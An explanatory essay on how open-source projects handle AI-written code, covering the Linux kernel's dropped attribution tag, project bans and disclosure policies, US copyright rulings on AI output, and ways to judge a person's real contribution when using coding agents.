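The Linux kernel's first disclosure rule for AI-written code lasted less than a year. Its guide originally asked for a line naming the AI tool and the exact model, such as "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus". In July, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening this to "Assisted-by: LLM". He argued that naming models gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers almost no information. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated the proposal in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* and mentioned that at least one maintainer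 was already deleting the tags before applying patches. The guide had the shorter form by August.

Others wanted to drop the tag altogether because the information was unreliable and nobody had explained its purpose. Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, objected in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. He wanted to know when someone had used AI so that he could review the patch accordingly, and wrote that if people lied about it, "that's on them".

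In October, the maintainers removed the requirement, as Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. The current guide contains no format for the tag. According to an LWN article quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how people made their patches, but they suggested putting this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches.

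A cover letter gives the reviewer the information Kroah-Hartman wanted, but doesn't put it in the record of each change. LPAR, a personal blog, complains that when serious defects turn up, it will be hard to tell whether AI wrote the faulty code. OpenInfra instead asks for a machine-readable label, so that people can trace the code's origin later. The kernel's decision also affects research, because anyone who counts AI-written kernel changes by their tags will now find fewer, even if the actual number hasn't fallen.

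By then Torvalds had become more openly favourable to AI. In July he wrote that Linux is "not one of those anti-AI projects" and that people who object can make their own version or leave (quoted in Willison, 2026). In October he called a ban on AI "utterly stupid", according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026).

### Bans, and rules about who writes the explanation

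Some projects ban AI-generated contributions. Gentoo, a version of Linux, did so in 2024. Its council cited copyright risk, code quality and ethical concerns, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). NetBSD, another operating system, classes AI-generated code as "tainted" but allows it with prior written approval from its core developers.

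The survey *We Permit the Use of AI, but…* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports several bans in force in August 2026. The programming language Zig accepts no AI-generated code or prose, and NLnet Labs requires a human author for all code and documentation. The video downloader yt-dlp forbids AI tools for any kind of contribution.

Careful review by the submitter can improve the quality of the code, but that is only one of Gentoo's three concerns. A reviewer can't tell that a model has copied a passage from someone else's program unless they know the original, and review doesn't address objections to how companies build these models. Under a complete ban, the contributor would have to write the code again without AI, however well they understood the agent's version.

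The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that also writes software, shares many of the ethical worries but decided against a ban. EFF says AI use is so widespread that a ban would be impractical to enforce, and that banning tools goes against its general ethos. It asks contributors to disclose AI use, understand the code they submit, and have a human write the comments and documentation. EFF says that when contributors don't understand their code, its maintainers end up restructuring it instead of just reviewing it.

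The rule about comments makes sense because a useful comment often contains something that isn't in the code. In the shop's date function, the comment might be that British customers write the day first. To write that, someone has to find out why the function needs a country, and might then realize that 3/4/2026 could mean April 3 or March 4. But they could also ask an AI for the explanation and reword it.

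Many projects that allow AI-written code still want people to write their own messages. In the survey by Hora and colleagues, 28% of policies ban AI from comments, discussions or reviews, while 14% permit it. A complete ban is hard on people who don't write English well. Directus, a data-management tool, lets contributors use AI to draft or translate what they write, and LLVM makes an exception for translation.

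### How common these rules are

The survey followed a smaller one by two of the same researchers, reported in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026). Both surveys started from the most popular active projects on GitHub, and the later one added 36 well-known projects and organisations, including Linux and LLVM.

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Popular projects searched | 1,000 | 2,000 |
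| Policies found | 118 | 281 |
| Permit or encourage AI-written code | 78% | 83% |
| Discourage it (first) or forbid it (second) | 22% | 15% |
| Require disclosure | 51% | 49% |
| Require human involvement | 74% | 67% |

Comparing the two surveys can't establish a trend toward permission, because the second also covers less popular projects and uses different categories. For example, it counts only projects that require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or explaining the code. The percentages also leave out projects without a policy, and the researchers found a written AI policy in only about 12% of the popular projects in either survey.

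Nearly all the rules are recent. Hora and colleagues also tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy and found that projects had created 84 of them in 2026. Maintainers had already revised about half.

A contributor who follows one project's rules can break another's. The RustPython project asks for an "Assisted-by" line that names the model, while the project behind Requests, a popular Python library, tells contributors to remove any line naming an AI as co-author and "take full ownership of every line". The ClickHouse database project doesn't require disclosure because it considers AI a normal tool, like a keyboard. The Godot game engine project has tried to define "substantial" code and presumes that anything under 15 lines is trivial, which would include the shop's faulty six-line date fix.

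A few projects ask much less of people. Gemini Voyager, a browser extension, tells contributors they don't need to fully understand every line their agent wrote. Hora and colleagues found only nine policies that explicitly accept less than a high level of human involvement.

There is little evidence so far about what these policies achieve. Hora and colleagues describe a study of 385 AI policies by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, which found more disclosure, more engagement from maintainers and richer discussion in reviews after projects adopted them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that the study also found differences in code quality. These are associations, and a project that writes a policy may be tightening its reviews in other ways at the same time. A disclosure rule should also increase disclosure even if people read their agents' code no more carefully than before. Hora and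 colleagues leave to future work the question of whether contributors and maintainers follow the rules.

### Enforcing a rule about understanding

A project can't watch contributors read code, so it needs another way to enforce the rule, and a maintainer has to decide whom to punish. The most common measures in the survey by Hora and colleagues are closing pull requests with little or no review and banning people. Ghostty, a terminal program, also puts people who submit bad AI-written code on a public list that other projects can use.

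Projects can guess wrong about who used AI. The Deno project, which makes a system for running JavaScript programs, says it will reject a pull request if it suspects undisclosed AI use. It could easily reject work from someone who didn't use AI but writes like a chatbot. A participant in the kernel thread about removing the tag claims that bad AI-written patches are usually easy to spot by their ornate descriptions and pointless rewrites. He may well be right about the bad ones, but he can't know how many AI-written patches he failed to notice.

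Contributors also have a reason to lie about using AI if disclosing it brings a stricter review, as Rahman and colleagues' survey suggests it does. OpenInfra tries to remove that reason by holding AI-assisted work to the same standard as any other and telling reviewers not to reject a change because of its label. This is fairer to honest contributors, but it may discourage reviewers from using the label as Kroah-Hartman wanted.

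LLVM's golden rule partly avoids the problem, because a maintainer can apply it without knowing how the contributor produced the code. The maintainer can use it to reject a change that isn't worth reviewing, but not to check whether the contributor understands a change that is worth reviewing.

The maintainer can only learn that by asking. Suppose a stranger submits the date fix to the shop's project, and the maintainer asks what it does with 3/4/2026. In a written review, the stranger can pass the question to his agent and paste back the answer. The answer might expose the bug, but the maintainer could have asked an agent herself, so a contributor who only relays messages adds nothing. Ghostty's policy requires people to be able to explain their changes without AI, but nobody can check that in writing.

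Some projects require people to make a case for a change before maintainers will review any code. According to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), Ghostty requires each pull request to address an issue that its maintainers have already accepted, while tldraw, a drawing tool, automatically closes outsiders' pull requests and sends their proposals to a discussion. An AI can write the case too, but maintainers can reject a bad idea much faster than they can review 500 lines of code. The web browser Ladybird goes further and accepts pull requests only from its maintainers.

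A short live conversation would be a better test of understanding, and a project wouldn't need one for every change. Suppose it picks one change in ten at random and asks the submitter to explain it on a call, and that people who haven't read their code always fail. Someone who submits one unread change has a 10% chance of being caught, but someone who submits 12, like the account Lamb described at DataFusion, has a 72% chance. A project with 200 changes a week would hold 20 conversations, or five hours of calls at 15 minutes each.

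That is a lot to ask of volunteers, and some honest contributors would hate it or share no language with the maintainer. It also works only if the person has something to lose by failing. An employee or a long-standing contributor has a reputation to protect, but a stranger can come back the next day with a new account, as people did after Stenberg banned them. A project could respond by limiting each new account to one small change at a time until its owner has explained a few.

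## When prompting makes someone an author under copyright law

LLVM asks contributors to read every line of an agent's change and be able to explain it, and it calls the contributor the author. Under US copyright law, the author is whoever created the text, so a contributor could review the change perfectly and still own none of the copyright in it.

Copyright lets an author control who may copy and distribute a work. It arises automatically when the author writes the work down, though American owners generally have to apply to register it with the US Copyright Office before they can sue. Copyright covers programs as well as books and pictures. The work needs only a little creativity, but its author has to be human.

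### A picture with no human author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, challenged that last requirement. He applied to register a picture that his AI system, the Creativity Machine, had made. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain* explains that Thaler named the machine as the sole author and himself only as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal court and an appeals court agreed with it in 2023 and 2025.

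The appeal judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. Under the Act, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and an author's widow or children can inherit certain rights, which makes no sense if the author is a machine. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear the case on 2 March 2026. That left the appeal ruling in place without endorsing it, and the justices could still take up the question in a later case.

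Thaler had said he played no part in making the picture, so his case doesn't settle whether a person who tells the AI what to make is an author.

### Why the Copyright Office thinks prompts aren't enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with the technology generally available at the time, prompts alone don't give people enough control over the output to make them its authors. The main reason is that copyright covers only the particular way an author expresses an idea, while anyone may use the idea itself. In the Office's view, a prompt conveys ideas and the AI determines how they are expressed.

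To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt didn't mention the cat's breed, pose or expression, so Gemini supplied them, along with a stray human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat.

The US Copyright Office doesn't think revising a prompt many times strengthens a claim to authorship, because US copyright doesn't reward effort and each attempt leaves the result to chance again. Choosing the best result doesn't make someone an author either. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, told the Office that if he walked into a gallery wanting a painting of an elephant at sunset and found one, he still wouldn't have painted it.

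Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagreed, arguing that someone whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception should count as its author. Others pointed out that Jackson Pollock could own his paintings without controlling where every drop of paint landed. The Office replied that authorship depends on control rather than predictability, and that Pollock chose the colours and layers and placed the paint with his own movements.

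That reply weakens the Office's point about dice. If Gemini drew the same cat every time, Gemini would still have determined the breed. The distinction between ideas and expression is the better argument, and it applies even to a perfectly predictable AI. The Office accepts that future systems might give users so much control that the machine's part becomes "rote or mechanical", in which case prompting could be enough for authorship.

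### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen has taken the question to a federal court in Colorado. He used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a state art competition. By his account, he entered prompts at least 624 times, picked one image, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Copyright Office offered to register his own changes if he disclaimed the image Midjourney had made. He declined, and the Office refused to register the work.

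Allen argues that lucky accidents have never prevented an artist from owning a work. He also compares AI with cameras, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. In its brief, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office compares him with a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one. Allen refused to disclose his prompts, so the Office couldn't compare them with the picture.

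The part of the brief most relevant to code is a footnote stating that the case doesn't concern newer models, released from early 2025, that let people edit an image step by step in plain English. Nothing in the record suggests that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th, and he could only accept or reject each image as a whole. A coding agent usually works on the existing draft, so the user's tenth instruction builds on the first nine. A ruling against Allen wouldn't necessarily apply to someone who directs an agent that way.

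The law firm McBrayer expected the Colorado court to decide the case by the third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). In late November, Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, still relied on the Thaler rulings to say that authors must be human. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Colorado court hadn't decided by then.

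Even if the court rules, its decision may not clarify much about prompting in general. The court is reviewing whether the Office acted lawfully and reasonably on the evidence it had, and the Office refused registration because Allen wouldn't disclaim part of the picture.

### Three ways to own part of the result

People who use AI can still hold copyright in their own work if it is visible in the output. An artist drew a mask-like face with roses growing from it and had an AI turn the drawing into a realistic picture. The Copyright Office registered the parts of the drawing still recognisable in the picture, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems, but not the realistic lighting. The Office refused to register a photograph that someone else had an AI redo in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, partly because the original photograph wasn't clearly visible in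 the result.

In the same way, a programmer who writes half a module and has an agent finish it keeps the rights to her half. A prompt can also make her an author in this way, and her claim is stronger the more closely the prompt resembles the code. If she dictates the exact wording of an error message and the agent copies it into the program, those words are hers if they are creative enough to protect. The same could be true of a prompt that sets out a function almost line by line, if her choices survive in the finished code.

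A person can also make creative changes to what the AI produced. The copyright then covers the changes but not the AI's text underneath.

People can own the copyright in a creative selection or arrangement of AI-made material. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the U.S. Copyright Office protected the human-written text and the author's selection and layout of the pictures, but not the individual pictures, which came from Midjourney. Choosing one output from many doesn't count, and the Office generally won't register an arrangement of only two or three elements. A programmer who combines dozens of AI-written functions might qualify, but her claim would be weaker than the comic author's if the program needs the functions in a certain order to work.

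### Function and expression in code

Copyright doesn't cover procedures, systems or methods of operation, so it can protect a program's text but not what the program does. The most valuable decision in the shop's date fix is the rule that British customers write the day first, which anyone may use. The six lines that implement it may involve so little creative choice that nobody would own them even if a person had typed every character.

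The nearest precedent for prompting a coding agent is *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), in which a woman had told a company's programmers what tasks its software should perform and how it should sort data. She did none of the coding, and the appeals court held that she was not an author. A person who gives Claude the same instructions would have no better claim. Even if Claude followed every correction exactly, that person would still have told it what the program should do and left it to write the code.

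In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, by contrast, a man gave a printing firm a set of maps and directed in detail how to combine them. The court decided that he could be the author because the printer had only carried out his design. Someone who dictates code line by line would be in a similar position, but people who use agents mostly want to avoid that.

So someone can make every important decision about a program and own very little of it. The specification that Craycraft's consultant prepared for Claude could be protected as a document, since the Office accepts that a creative prompt can have its own copyright, but that gives nobody rights in Claude's code. On the Office's reasoning, approving AI-generated code doesn't make Google's engineers its authors either. A reviewer who creatively rewrote half of an agent's code would gain some rights in it, even if therewriting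 was unnecessary.

### A module that is one third rewritten

Suppose the shop needs a module that works out delivery dates. A programmer writes a two-page specification and gives it to an agent. She rejects the first two drafts because they get public holidays wrong, and keeps the third. She then rewrites 300 of its 900 lines and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Her work | What could be registered | What she can't claim |
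|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | Its text, as a separate document | The rules for working out delivery dates |
| Rejecting two drafts | Nothing | The draft she kept |
| Rewriting 300 lines | The creative parts of her new text | Anything left of the agent's text |
| Keeping 600 lines | Nothing | All 600 lines, which she must disclaim |

The programmer doesn't automatically own all 300 lines she rewrote. If she only renamed some variables, she may have added nothing creative, but if she rethought how the code handles holidays and rewrote it from scratch, she probably added something creative. The Copyright Office decides case by case and sets no percentage threshold. She might also have a claim to the module's arrangement if she reorganised it creatively. Since she works for the shop, any rights would normally belong to it.

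In its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), the U.S. Copyright Office tells applicants to disclose AI-generated material unless the amount is trivial, and to describe briefly what the human author contributed. A programmer who revised AI-generated code could claim "revised source code" and exclude "AI-generated source code" without having to mark each line.

The Office has accepted such applications. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *U.S. Copyright Office allows registration of computer programs* (2025) found that the Office was registering programs with the AI-generated source code excluded. By January 2026, the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI, up from hundreds a year earlier, though it doesn't say how many were programs. Thaler's and Allen's cases are about pictures, and courts don't appear to have ruled yet on who owns AI-written code.

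If another company copied the module, such a short disclaimer wouldn't show which lines belonged to the shop. The project's history could, if the programmer saved the agent's draft before she started rewriting. If she saved only the finished version, the shop might struggle to prove what she wrote. Claiming the whole module would also be risky, because a court can invalidate a registration when the applicant knowingly fails to exclude someone else's material, as a court in New Mexico did in 2023.

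### Where prompting counts for more

Some other countries give more weight to prompting. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man who had made an image with the AI system Stable Diffusion was the image's author. He had used more than 150 prompts and then made adjustments, and the court decided that the image reflected his own intellectual work. Japan's 2024 guidelines also list the number of attempts and the choice among several outputs as factors, while the US Copyright Office gives neither any weight.

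The Chinese ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a picture. If a court applied the same reasoning to code, the programmer's instructions and corrections could help her claim authorship of the 600 lines she didn't rewrite.

A 1988 UK law gives 50 years of protection to works that a computer generates without a human author, and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. All 900 lines of the delivery module could therefore have an owner in Britain. It's less clear whether the person who made the arrangements would be the programmer, her employer or the company that built the agent.

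Britain's Intellectual Property Office reviewed the rule in 2022 and left it unchanged, noting that no court had applied it to AI. In December 2024, the government began another consultation that covered computer-generated works. Both the British rule and the Chinese ruling stood when the US Copyright Office described them in January 2025, but either country's position could have changed since.

### Open-source licences on code without an owner

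An open-source licence lets people copy code on certain conditions. It works because copying without permission would infringe somebody's copyright. If nobody owns the copyright in a piece of code, nobody needs permission to copy it, and a project can't use copyright to enforce its licence conditions on that code.

This matters most for licences such as the GPL, which the Linux kernel uses. Anyone who distributes a modified version of a GPL program must offer its source code under the same terms. Suppose the shop releases its delivery module under the GPL and a competitor copies only the 600 lines the agent wrote. In the United States, the competitor could probably use them in a closed-source product. If it also copied the programmer's protected rewrites, it would have to follow the licence. A project with a more permissive licence, which requires little more than credit, loses less when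 some of its code is unprotected.

A mostly human-written project doesn't lose its copyright when it merges an agent's code, because the people who wrote the rest still own their parts. But the licence protects less of the project as the share of AI-written code grows. If agents wrote nearly everything and people only reviewed it, the licence might protect very little. The project could try to enforce the licence as a contract, but only against someone who had agreed to it.

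A company that wants to take only the unowned lines has to know which ones they are. The kernel's decision to stop requiring an AI tag makes those lines harder to identify, which may discourage copying. But it could also make it harder for the kernel's developers to prove which lines they own if they have to enforce the licence in court.

Code that the submitter doesn't own may still belong to someone else, because an AI can reproduce part of an existing program whose owner keeps the copyright. A contributor may be able to sign off on code that nobody owns, but signing off doesn't create a copyright for the project to license.

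Copyright law also differs by country. If British courts decided that the shop owned the agent's 600 lines, the competitor could be free to copy them in New York but still need to follow the GPL in London.

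## How to tell a substantial contribution from a prompt

Whoever owns the copyright, people will still ask whether a programmer who used an agent did anything worth calling her own, and they can mean several things by that. Maintainers of Kyverno, an open-source tool for enforcing rules on computer systems, wrote an AI policy after receiving 20 pull requests in 15 minutes. According to CNCF, the foundation Kyverno belongs to, the policy's motto is "Own your commit", which covers understanding the change's intent, checking that it is correct, taking responsibility for it and standing behind it. People who typed their own code mostly did all of these, but a person using an agent can easily do one without the others.

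Four separate standards help in judging a person's contribution: how much effort they spent, how much control they had over the result, how well they understand it, and whether they are willing to answer for it. Each sometimes gives the wrong answer when used alone.

### Where each standard fails

Suppose a programmer at the online shop spends a weekend getting an agent to fix the date function. She sends it 200 messages, most of which paste in an error or say "still wrong". The dates now work, but she doesn't know how, and she can't explain how the function reads 3/4/2026 any better than someone who sent one message. A maintainer who knows the code might see in two minutes that the function needs the customer's country. If we measured contributions by effort alone, the programmer's would count as larger than the maintainer's.

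Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied 18 pairs of students who had a week to build an application with coding agents. The median student worked for eight hours and read 30% of the agent's code before committing it. Of the 33 who answered a survey, 58% disagreed that they could explain any part of the code to a colleague. Students who read more of the code reported knowing it better (a correlation of 0.35). The correlation with hours worked was weaker (0.25) and could be chance in so small a group. These results are self-reported, and the assignment demanded 100,000 lines of code, which left little time for careful reading.

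Control is a better standard, but it matters what the person controlled. Someone could choose every name in a program without ever looking at its logic. A maintainer who tells the agent that British customers write the day first in dates controls almost none of the text, but the function's correctness depends on what she said. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) therefore traces who shaped the goals during the work, rather than who wrote which parts of the final text or code. Participants in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) also attributed ownership to whoever defined the intent and guided the process.

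This is fairer to the maintainer, but it makes exaggerated claims easy. One student in Pinto and colleagues' study took credit for 70% of a project's ideas and had read none of its code. The project's specifications were supposed to record such ideas, but an agent had committed all of the specifications.

Understanding is closer to what maintainers ask for, but it isn't a contribution by itself. In Robby on Rails' *Humans in the Loop*, the creator of Oh My Zsh, a popular add-on for the command line, says that contributors must understand every line they submit. If the code breaks, they should be able to debug it without having an AI regenerate it. But someone who spends a year studying the Linux kernel may understand parts of it better than the people who change it, without having contributed to it.

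In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) imagines a model that writes a division by zero into a university's enrolment system. A developer skims the change and approves it, and a student can't enrol. Reviewing the change didn't make the developer its author. A closer reading would have helped the student only if it had led the developer to stop or correct the change.

Willingness to answer for code is the easiest standard to meet. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found that all four practitioners it examined kept people responsible for the outcome. One treats every line as if he had written it himself. The paper also quotes a developer who no longer reads most of the code. Seventeen of the students felt responsible for their code's defects, but six of them couldn't modify it without the agent.

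Camargo also describes an experiment by Seo, Deldari and Mentis with 30 participants. The more the AI contributed, the less participants felt that the code was theirs, but their willingness to be accountable for it stayed fairly steady. If people accept responsibility for code regardless of how much they contributed, their acceptance isn't evidence of a substantial contribution.

### Whether directing an agent is an achievement

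In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) judge an achievement by four things: the value of the result, whether the person played a significant part that wasn't just luck, how much effort, time or training she put in, and whether she acted voluntarily. They argue that automation often weakens the first three. Work still produces good results, but fewer of them are anyone's achievement, which they call an achievement gap.

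People who direct machines are a partial exception because they still do the creative part, as when engineers design a car that robots build. But the designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, weren't responsible for its particular winning moves, which surprised them too. A programmer is in much the same position when her agent comes up with an algorithm she would never have thought of.

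One reply is that choosing and refusing well is itself an achievement. An editor who turns down forty manuscripts and publishes a great one deserves credit for recognising it, even though she didn't write it. Danaher and Nyholm's own conditions allow for this. They point out that a professional may find a marathon easier than a beginner does, but only after years of training. Similarly, a maintainer who rejects a draft in ten seconds may be drawing on years of experience.

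The condition about luck helps to show when choosing counts as a contribution. Suppose 20% of an agent's drafts are wrong. One programmer accepts them all, so 80% of her changes are good, the same as if she hadn't reviewed them. A second programmer notices three quarters of the wrong drafts and sends them back until they are right, so 95% of her changes are good, and the extra 15 percentage points are her achievement.

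You can't tell from a single good change which programmer approved it, though. The second programmer's contribution is in the drafts she refused. That contribution shrinks as agents improve. If only 2% of drafts were wrong, the same skill would add 1.5 points, although a few of those refusals could matter a great deal.

Other philosophers doubt that achievement gaps are as serious as they sound. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* argues that the worry rests on several conceptual ambiguities. Scripter, in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes the claim that automation opens some gaps from the claim that it leaves people with fewer chances to achieve things overall. In programming, the first claim could easily be true and the second false, because a programmer may lose the satisfaction of writing a good date function but gain the chance to design a whole ordering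 system.

### Why blame comes more easily than credit

Someone who submits an agent's change unread will get little credit if it works, but plenty of blame if it loses the shop's orders. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that this is justified, because carelessness is enough to make someone blameworthy, while credit requires some effort, talent or sacrifice. This is also why willingness to answer for code doesn't show that someone contributed to it. It makes it fair to blame them, but people can deserve blame without having contributed anything.

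Ordinary people seem to judge roughly this way. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues analysed answers from 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Depending on the version, Robin had written the post without AI, with a standard AI model, or with a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

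When the post helped people, Robin got less credit for writing it with the standard model than for writing it without AI. The difference was 12 points in China, 19 in Britain and 25 in the United States. (A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore.) When the post spread harmful disinformation, using AI didn't significantly reduce the blame in any of the three countries, and British participants blamed Robin more for using it.

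People gave Robin about as much credit for using a model trained on Robin's own writing as for writing without AI, apparently because they counted the earlier work that had shaped the result. A maintainer whose agent imitates code she spent years writing might hope for the same treatment, but the experiment covered only a blog post. The person in it also only skimmed the text, so it doesn't show how much credit careful review would earn. Earp and colleagues warn that unequal credit and blame could discourage people from admitting that they used AI.

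### What reviewers look for

Reviewers can't observe a stranger's effort or understanding, so they look for signs of both. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* defines reviewability as the extent to which a pull request provides the context, evidence, limits and accountable human engagement that let reviewers spend their effort productively. It describes a survey of 239 practitioners, apparently the same people Rahman and colleagues surveyed, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

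A change can be correct and still be hard to review if nobody explains why it touches the payment code. Even an unfinished change can be easy to review if its author says what is missing.

Passing automated tests isn't enough. The survey's respondents considered changes that reorganise code without altering what it does and that had passed all the automated checks. About 52% would probably accept one from a person without further explanation, compared with 20% if an AI had generated it. The real gap may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on explanation.

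Before reviewing an AI-written change in detail, 57% of respondents want a clear description or statement of intent, and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. About half tend to put off reviewing very large changes that aren't split into parts, and 46% put off reviewing changes to unfamiliar code when they come without context or reasons.

A newcomer's behaviour in the current review matters most. Of the respondents, 82% gave great weight to a professional response to the first comments, 81% to evidence of testing beyond "it works for me", and 78% to a suitable scope. Only 23% gave as much weight to an active GitHub profile.

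If a change arrives without these things, the reviewer has to work out the missing reasons and do the missing checks. The paper calls this work "reviewability debt". Most respondents would still give a newcomer a chance. If they suspected a careless AI submission, 56% would ask the contributor to demonstrate understanding before the review, the most common choice, and 13% would close it if it looked like unmodified AI output.

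An agent can now produce many of the signs reviewers look for. A clear description used to suggest that its writer understood the change. Vague AI-generated descriptions still put reviewers off, but an agent that has read the project's history can write specific ones.

Other signs are useful whoever produced them. A small change is easier to review even if an agent chose its size, and a reviewer can run a test to confirm that it fails on the old code and passes on the new. But an agent working alone could produce both the small change and the test. The change would then be easy to review, except that nobody would be responsible for it, and the request would be the only human contribution.

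*Who Pays the Review Cost?* argues that contributors can hardly respond well to feedback unless they understand the change, which is doubtful when an agent can write the reply. Oh My Zsh's maintainers have noticed polished comments that seem disconnected from the code, but they might not recognize an agent's comments if those matched the code. Promising to maintain the code is even easier, and it can take months to find out whether the contributor meant it.

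### One change at five levels

Suppose the shop discovers that its date problem affects more than one function. Customers type dates at the checkout and on the gift page, and staff at the London warehouse type them month first because their software came from an American office. The fix for all three forms comes to 400 lines. The programmer could contribute to it at any of five levels:

1. She gives the agent the complaint and submits the result unread.
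2. She doesn't read the code either, but she types 3/4/2026 into each form and checks which date the shop stores.
3. She reads all 400 lines until she can explain them, and changes nothing.
4. She writes down the rule for each form, rejects a draft that guesses the order from the numbers, has the agent record a date order for each form instead, and rewrites 100 lines.
5. She writes the code that interprets dates by hand, and the AI fills in the rest.

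The table compares these levels with the four standards, US copyright law, and the requirement in LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* that contributors read AI-written code before asking others to review it. Its entries apply if she labels the AI's part, as LLVM also requires, and has read whatever the AI wrote at levels 4 and 5.

| Level | LLVM's reading rule | US copyright in the code | Effort | Control | Understanding | Answering for it |
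|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Submitted unread | Fails | None | Minutes | The request | None | Can only accept blame |
| 2. Tested but unread | Fails | None | Under an hour | The request, and refusal if a test fails | What it does with the dates she tried | Can vouch for those dates |
| 3. Read and explainable | Passes | None | An hour or two | The request, and refusal of any part | Good | Can explain and repair it |
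| 4. Specified, redesigned and edited | Passes | Her creative edits, perhaps the arrangement | A day or more | The design and 100 lines | Good | Can explain and repair it |
| 5. Core written by hand | Passes | The core, if creative enough | A day or more | The core's logic and text | Good | Can explain and repair it |

If she sent 200 messages before submitting the result unread, only the effort column would change.

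LLVM's rule separates levels 2 and 3, while copyright separates levels 3 and 4.

Levels 2 and 3 could also rank in the opposite order. If the agent treated all London dates as day first, testing the warehouse form would expose the mistake, as long as she knew what the staff meant by 3/4/2026. Someone who read every line without knowing about the American software could miss it. The tester would then have done more for the warehouse, but LLVM's rule would still rank the reader higher, which is sensible for a project whose maintainers need to discuss the code with the contributor.

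Copyright has a similar problem with levels 4 and 5. The programmer who wrote the core by hand has the simplest claim to ownership, even if her 200 lines are wrong because she forgot about the warehouse. The programmer who specified the rules and rejected the bad draft may own less of the code, although the program works.

If a substantial contribution requires both control and understanding, level 4 clearly qualifies and level 1 is only a prompt. Level 2 can add something valuable, but it doesn't meet the understanding standard. Level 3 is the hardest to judge because it depends on whether she would have rejected a bad draft. If the agent happened to get everything right, her approval looks the same as that of someone who would have accepted anything.

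### Records that show a person's part

Memory is a poor guide to who did what. For 15 of the students in Pinto and colleagues' study, the share of the code they claimed had no relation to how often they declared in their commits that they had written or edited code by hand (correlation 0.02). Some may have forgotten to declare it.

Feeling ownership of code isn't enough to show a substantial contribution either. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI considered 45% of their submitted code their own, compared with 81% for those who worked without it. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) used a more careful method for image editing, in which people marked their contributions from memory and then saw the editing history for each part of the picture.

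*Who Pays the Review Cost?* recommends that projects keep a "stewardship trace", a record of what the AI generated, what a person revised, which checks she ran, what remains uncertain and who will maintain the code. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want a similar record for academic articles, with the prompts and the AI's text in an appendix.

For the shop's dates, the most useful records would be those made during the work. A specification saved before the code was written would show that whoever wrote the specification, perhaps the programmer, had already thought about the warehouse. The rejected draft would show that the programmer refused something, especially if it came with a note that it would get a British customer's 3/4/2026 wrong. A test that the rejected draft fails and the final version passes would show that her refusal made a difference.

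The agent's saved draft is useful for a copyright claim and would also show which 100 lines she rewrote. Her answers in review can show what she understands. The best answers explain something that isn't in the code, such as why the warehouse staff write dates differently from the customers.

People can forge these records too. One team in Pinto and colleagues' study asked its agent for specifications that would appear to date from the project's first day. The team then replaced the project's history, which had 39 commits and no specifications. The new version had 75 commits, and 22 of them added specifications, including three dated before the repository existed. The researchers used GitHub's own log of such replacements to recover the original. A programmer who wants others to believe her records should therefore keep at least some of them where she can't rewrite them.
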